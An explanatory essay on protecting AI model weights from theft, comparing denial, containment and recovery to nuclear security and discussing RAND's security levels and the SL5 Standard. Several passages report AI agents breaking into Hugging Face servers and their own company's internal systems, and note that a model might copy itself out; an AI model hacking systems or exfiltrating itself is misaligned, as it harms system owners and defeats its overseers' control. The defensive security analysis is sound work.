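Like a nuclear site, an AI company has to decide by what point it must stop a thief. It mostly has to choose between denial and containment, because a company that loses a complete, readable copy of its weights can rarely get it back.

### Denial: nobody gets a readable copy

For weights, denial of access is best defined as preventing anyone from getting a readable copy, since a thief can't use an encrypted drive without the key.

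An AI company has one advantage over a plutonium plant, which is that its researchers can run a model, and even retrain it, without being able to copy it, whereas chemists who work with plutonium have to handle it. RAND recommends that companies worried about criminal gangs or disloyal employees let staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard. Even a tool that reads out one weight at a time is unsafe, because someone could run it repeatedly until they had all the weights.

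Some research needs more access than that. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, often use tools that can read all the weights. RAND suggests an isolated room where they can work freely but can't connect to a network or bring in a storage device. RAND would allow 50 people to use such a room and 20 to copy the weights. Some of the experts it interviewed thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

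For models that serve customers, RAND proposes a sealed, tamperproof device that can run the model but has no way to release the weights. RAND knew of no working example in 2024.

Denial also has to cover every copy of the weights. A separate RAND list of 19 controls for model weights includes regular backups, which protect the company against losing its model, but each backup is another copy that a thief could steal.

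### Containment: the weights can't leave

Under containment, an intruder may reach readable weights but must not get a complete copy out. The company can cut the network connection, halt a suspicious job or search people at the exits. Cutting the connection works only if a person or software detects the transfer before it finishes, and the transfer may take only minutes.

A hardware limit on outgoing data works without an alarm, like a gate that is always too narrow for the canister. For its second-highest security level, RAND suggests limiting the total data sent over all outgoing connections to about 5 percent of the weights' size per year. A thief would then need 20 years to send out the whole file, or two and a half years if they first compressed it to an eighth of its size. RAND advises companies setting the limit to assume that a thief needs only a tenth of the file, or less. Its experts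 argued heatedly about this measure, which some considered extremely useful and others thought ineffective and very disruptive to normal work.

Searching people for memory cards is less reliable than making sure nobody can plug one in, because a card can be as small as a fingernail. RAND suggests removing USB ports or filling them with glue.

A company can also try to catch the thief before the transfer starts. One method is a honeypot, such as a fake copy of the weights on a poorly protected server. No employee has any reason to open the copy, so opening it sets off an alarm. But RAND reports that many experts think honeypots don't work.

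Containment has the same weakness for weights as for plutonium, because some attackers can do harm without taking the material away. An intruder who controls the servers could run the model there without its safeguards and use it to plan other attacks. A limit on outgoing data would slow the intruder only if they needed long answers. The company has to retake control of the servers to stop them.

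### Recapture: taking back the machines

A company can often retake a machine without sending anyone into the building. It can disconnect the machine, cancel the logins the intruder used and reinstall the software from a clean copy.

Even if armed intruders held a server hall, the company could cut the power. The readable weights would soon vanish from the servers' memory, and if the company kept the decryption key elsewhere, the intruders would have only encrypted drives. They could still take hostages or wreck the equipment, but they could no longer copy readable weights.

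Recapture doesn't bring back data that has already left. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Even if Hugging Face regained control of all 41 servers, the downloaded copies would still exist. OpenAI could at least delete them, which a hostile thief would not do.

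Hackers stole data from Fireworks, an AI infrastructure company, in two breaches in October 2026 (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). Fireworks discovered the first breach on October 6. The second came on October 23, through a cloud provider that hosted some of its research machines, so securing the first route would not have been enough.

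The hackers took billing records, login credentials, datasets and other AI-related data. Fireworks has been revoking the stolen credentials, which makes them useless, but it can't revoke a dataset. Greig doesn't report that the hackers took any weights. If they had, revoking credentials would not have stopped them from running the model.

### Recovery: what happened after LLaMA leaked

In February 2023, Meta released a language model called LLaMA to researchers it approved case by case. CyberScoop reported that someone then posted a download link on 4chan, an online message board, and that the model was soon available through several torrents. A torrent lets people download pieces of a file from one another, so there is no central server to shut down.

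At least two weeks after the leak, Meta (2023) sent a copyright notice to GitHub, a website where programmers share code. GitHub applied it to a network of 403 linked repositories. But the notice applied only to GitHub. It could not delete copies people had already downloaded or stop them from sharing the model elsewhere.

That June, two US senators wrote that the leak had made the model "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse After ‘Leak’*, 2023).

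Meta had already planned to share LLaMA with many researchers, so it may not have tried as hard to contain the leak as a company that had lost a dangerous model would. But it's hard to see what else would have worked once strangers in many countries had the file.

A spy would probably be even harder to deal with than the people who shared LLaMA. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that thieves usually wouldn't profit from selling public access to a stolen model, because they couldn't match the original company's prices. If they use it privately, the company has nobody to send a takedown notice to. The threat of prosecution may deter an employee, but a foreign government can protect its hackers and keep the file.

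Recovery works best when the thief doesn't yet have a complete, readable copy:

| What the thief has | What the company or police can do | Is the model safe again? |
|---|---|---|
| An encrypted drive but no key | Protect or destroy the key | Yes, unless the thief already has the key or can break the encryption |
| Part of the file, because the company cut the connection | Close the route and look for earlier transfers | Probably, if the part is small |
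| A readable drive, at the exit | Seize the drive | Yes, if the thief hasn't made another copy |
| A readable copy at home | Arrest the thief and search for every copy | Nobody can be sure |
| A copy that is already on torrents | Send takedown notices | No |

If a thief steals an encrypted drive but not its key, the company can encrypt its own copies with a new key and then destroy the old one. The stolen drive would stay unreadable even if the thief broke in again.

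A company that interrupts a transfer of stolen weights at 90 percent should not assume that the thief has nothing useful. Many large models consist of partly separate sections, and RAND warns that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities.

### RAND's five security levels

The most widely used scale for this kind of protection comes from the 2024 report by RAND, which drew on interviews with 32 experts. It has five levels, each defined by the attackers that a company should be able to stop:

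| Level | Attackers it should stop | Physical protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | The usual security at a cloud company's data centre |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Guarded data centres and a record of visitors |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees | At least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every route in, and frequent sweeps for intruders |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Guards and digital systems on every route, so that even two people together can't enter without further approval |
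| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Several armed guards at all times, and nobody works alone |

Physical protection is only a small part of each level. SL5 also requires eight independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. In 2024, RAND thought that SL5 was impossible to achieve at the time and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies.

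### The SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns the highest level into more detailed requirements. The first draft, from March 2026, covers the measures that take longest to prepare, such as new buildings and chips. It assumes an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

The design combines denial with containment. A company keeps its most dangerous models on a network with no connection to the outside world. Within that network, the weights stay in "weight enclaves". Each enclave is inside a single building and runs only approved and signed code.

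A hardware limit on each enclave's outgoing data should prevent theft even if nobody notices the attempt. The draft doesn't set a figure, because the right limit depends on the model's size and the expected attackers. Larger transfers have to go on encrypted drives under physical protection. This could make it impractical to train one model across several data centres, which Thiergart and colleagues list as an open problem.

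The rooms that house this network have to meet physical requirements too:

- continuous walls, floor and ceiling, normally without windows
- shielding against radio signals that could reveal data, and no wireless devices
- a mantrap at every entrance and exit, which is a small lobby with two doors that can't both open at once
- at least two authorized people present whenever anyone is inside, and an escort for everyone else
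- sensors on the entrances and inside the room

Someone must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if the protected material is in the open, or within 15 minutes if it is in locked containers. Running servers seem closer to material in the open. Even a 5-minute response might be too slow to stop a three-minute hardware attack like TEE.fail, unless the walls and doors added enough delay. The draft does not appear to set a number of guards or require them to carry weapons.

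A company's own security chief can certify that a building meets the standard, though Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this certification may be worth less than government approval. At Department of Energy sites, by comparison, only federal officials may accept a security risk.

The standard also does not fit every model. The protected network can't contain anything the public can reach, so a company could not use that network to serve customers over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves. Such a company might earn more by using a model internally than by selling access to it.

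### How close are AI companies to this?

Staff from Anthropic and OpenAI helped with the draft, but they and their employers don't necessarily endorse it. The group behind it wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft describes some of the requirements as "significant departures from current day standard practice", so companies presumably weren't meeting them in March 2026.

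OpenAI's own account of the Hugging Face incident supports the same conclusion. According to Axios, OpenAI's agents also broke into the company's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets. Anthropic and Meta have said their models hacked real systems during testing too.

These incidents show that a company's own AI models can behave like disloyal insiders. They don't show that anyone could have taken the companies' best weights, which may have had stronger protection. Thiergart and colleagues recognize that a model might try to copy itself out, and expect that defences against foreign states would also help against this, but the draft has no measures specifically for it.

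### Why Top Secret papers got less protection than plutonium

The US government has long protected secrets that a thief can copy. In its 1997 draft for contractors, the Department of Energy prescribed denial against theft of Category I material, but it told sites only to "detect or deter" the unauthorized disclosure or removal of classified papers.

A site could keep Top Secret papers in an approved safe if the safe had an alarm and guards could arrive within 15 minutes, or if guards inspected it every two hours. In a more secure area, a better lock or occasional patrols could be enough. Secret papers needed less protection. If a site kept them in an older filing cabinet with an alarm, guards could take up to 30 minutes to arrive.

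These times were too long to stop someone from copying papers once the safe was open. A spy who photographed a page every five seconds would have 180 pages after 15 minutes. If guards found a safe open and unattended, somebody had to check the contents by the next workday, or at once if there were signs of a compromise. The check could reveal that a page was missing, but not that someone had photographed it.

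The Department of Energy draft based the level of protection on the harm that a loss would cause but didn't otherwise explain the difference. One likely reason is that detecting the theft of a secret can limit the damage. A government can change its codes or rewrite a war plan once it knows a spy has seen them, but stolen plutonium is just as useful in a bomb after the theft is discovered.

Cost probably mattered too. A site may have only a few plutonium vaults but hundreds of safes, so it can't post guards beside every safe. An armed raid on a safe is also unlikely, because spies usually want their thefts to go unnoticed.

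Weights are like secret papers in that a thief can copy them and may want to do so quietly. But they are more like plutonium in that the owner can't make them stop working once they are stolen, so detecting the theft helps much less than it does with papers.

Unlike plutonium, model weights also lose value as better models appear. A defence that delays thieves for two and a half years might protect most of a model's commercial value, though an old model could still help someone build a weapon.

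The SL5 Standard takes its alarm response times from the intelligence agencies' rules for rooms that hold classified information. Those times make sense for catching someone who is tampering with a server. The limit on outgoing data matters more for preventing the theft of weights, because it doesn't depend on responders arriving.

### Can a company stop a state?

Some of the experts RAND interviewed said no system could ever be a serious obstacle to the most capable states, while others thought SL3 would already stop everyone. They agreed much more closely about weaker attackers, which suggests that nobody outside a few intelligence agencies knows what the strongest ones can do.

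The pessimists have a good case when a company keeps its weights on machines connected to the internet. RAND did not think standard products and practices could protect such a system from a determined state. The company would also have to guard against bribes and threats to its staff, and against sabotaged equipment from its suppliers. A state with the data centre on its own territory could send in its police.

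But a defence can be worth having even if the best attackers can beat it. Suppose ten groups try to steal a model, and each has a 30 percent chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 97 percent

Better security that cut each group's chance to 3 percent would reduce this to 26 percent. One very capable state might still get in, but the company would have kept the model from most of the others. That state might also have to spend more or wait longer.

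Another objection is that thieves may not need the weights. In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of copying the abilities of American models through distillation, which means training a new model on an existing one's answers. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the alleged targets included Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Armed guards can't prevent distillation, because whoever does it uses the same service as ordinary customers.

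This weakens the case for spending heavily to protect the weights of a model that anyone can query. It applies much less to a model that a company keeps to itself, since outsiders can't collect its answers without breaking in. If such a model is dangerous enough, the measures in the SL5 Standard are probably worth their cost. For an ordinary chatbot, they would cost far more than they are worth.

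### Where armed guards still matter

Guards can't stop a hacker in another country, and only two of the 19 controls on the RAND list concern physical security. But if a company disconnects its best model from the internet, hackers will have more reason to send someone into the building or recruit an employee.

Suppose intruders break into a server hall and need three minutes at a server to attach a device. An alarm sounds at the outer door, and guards arrive five minutes later. If the inner door holds for four minutes, the intruders need seven minutes in total, so the guards arrive two minutes before they finish. If it holds for only one minute, the intruders finish a minute before the guards arrive.

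The company could avoid this race by having the servers erase their keys and shut down within seconds of the alarm. The guards would no longer be the only protection for the weights. But each false alarm would interrupt the company's work, so managers might be tempted to turn the system off. If guards can reach the door quickly, the company can more safely wait to confirm that an alarm is real before erasing the keys.

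Someone also has to search for anything the intruders left behind. For SL5, RAND recommends weekly inspections for hidden devices and replaced cables. If a company relied only on those inspections, a device could stay in place for almost a week.

Unarmed guards could do much of this work, including searching people in the mantraps. Armed guards are for intruders who bring weapons to steal or destroy the servers or to force an employee to open the system. At SL5, RAND also recommends physical protection for senior managers and staff who handle sensitive material, since an attacker who can't get through the doors might follow one of them home.
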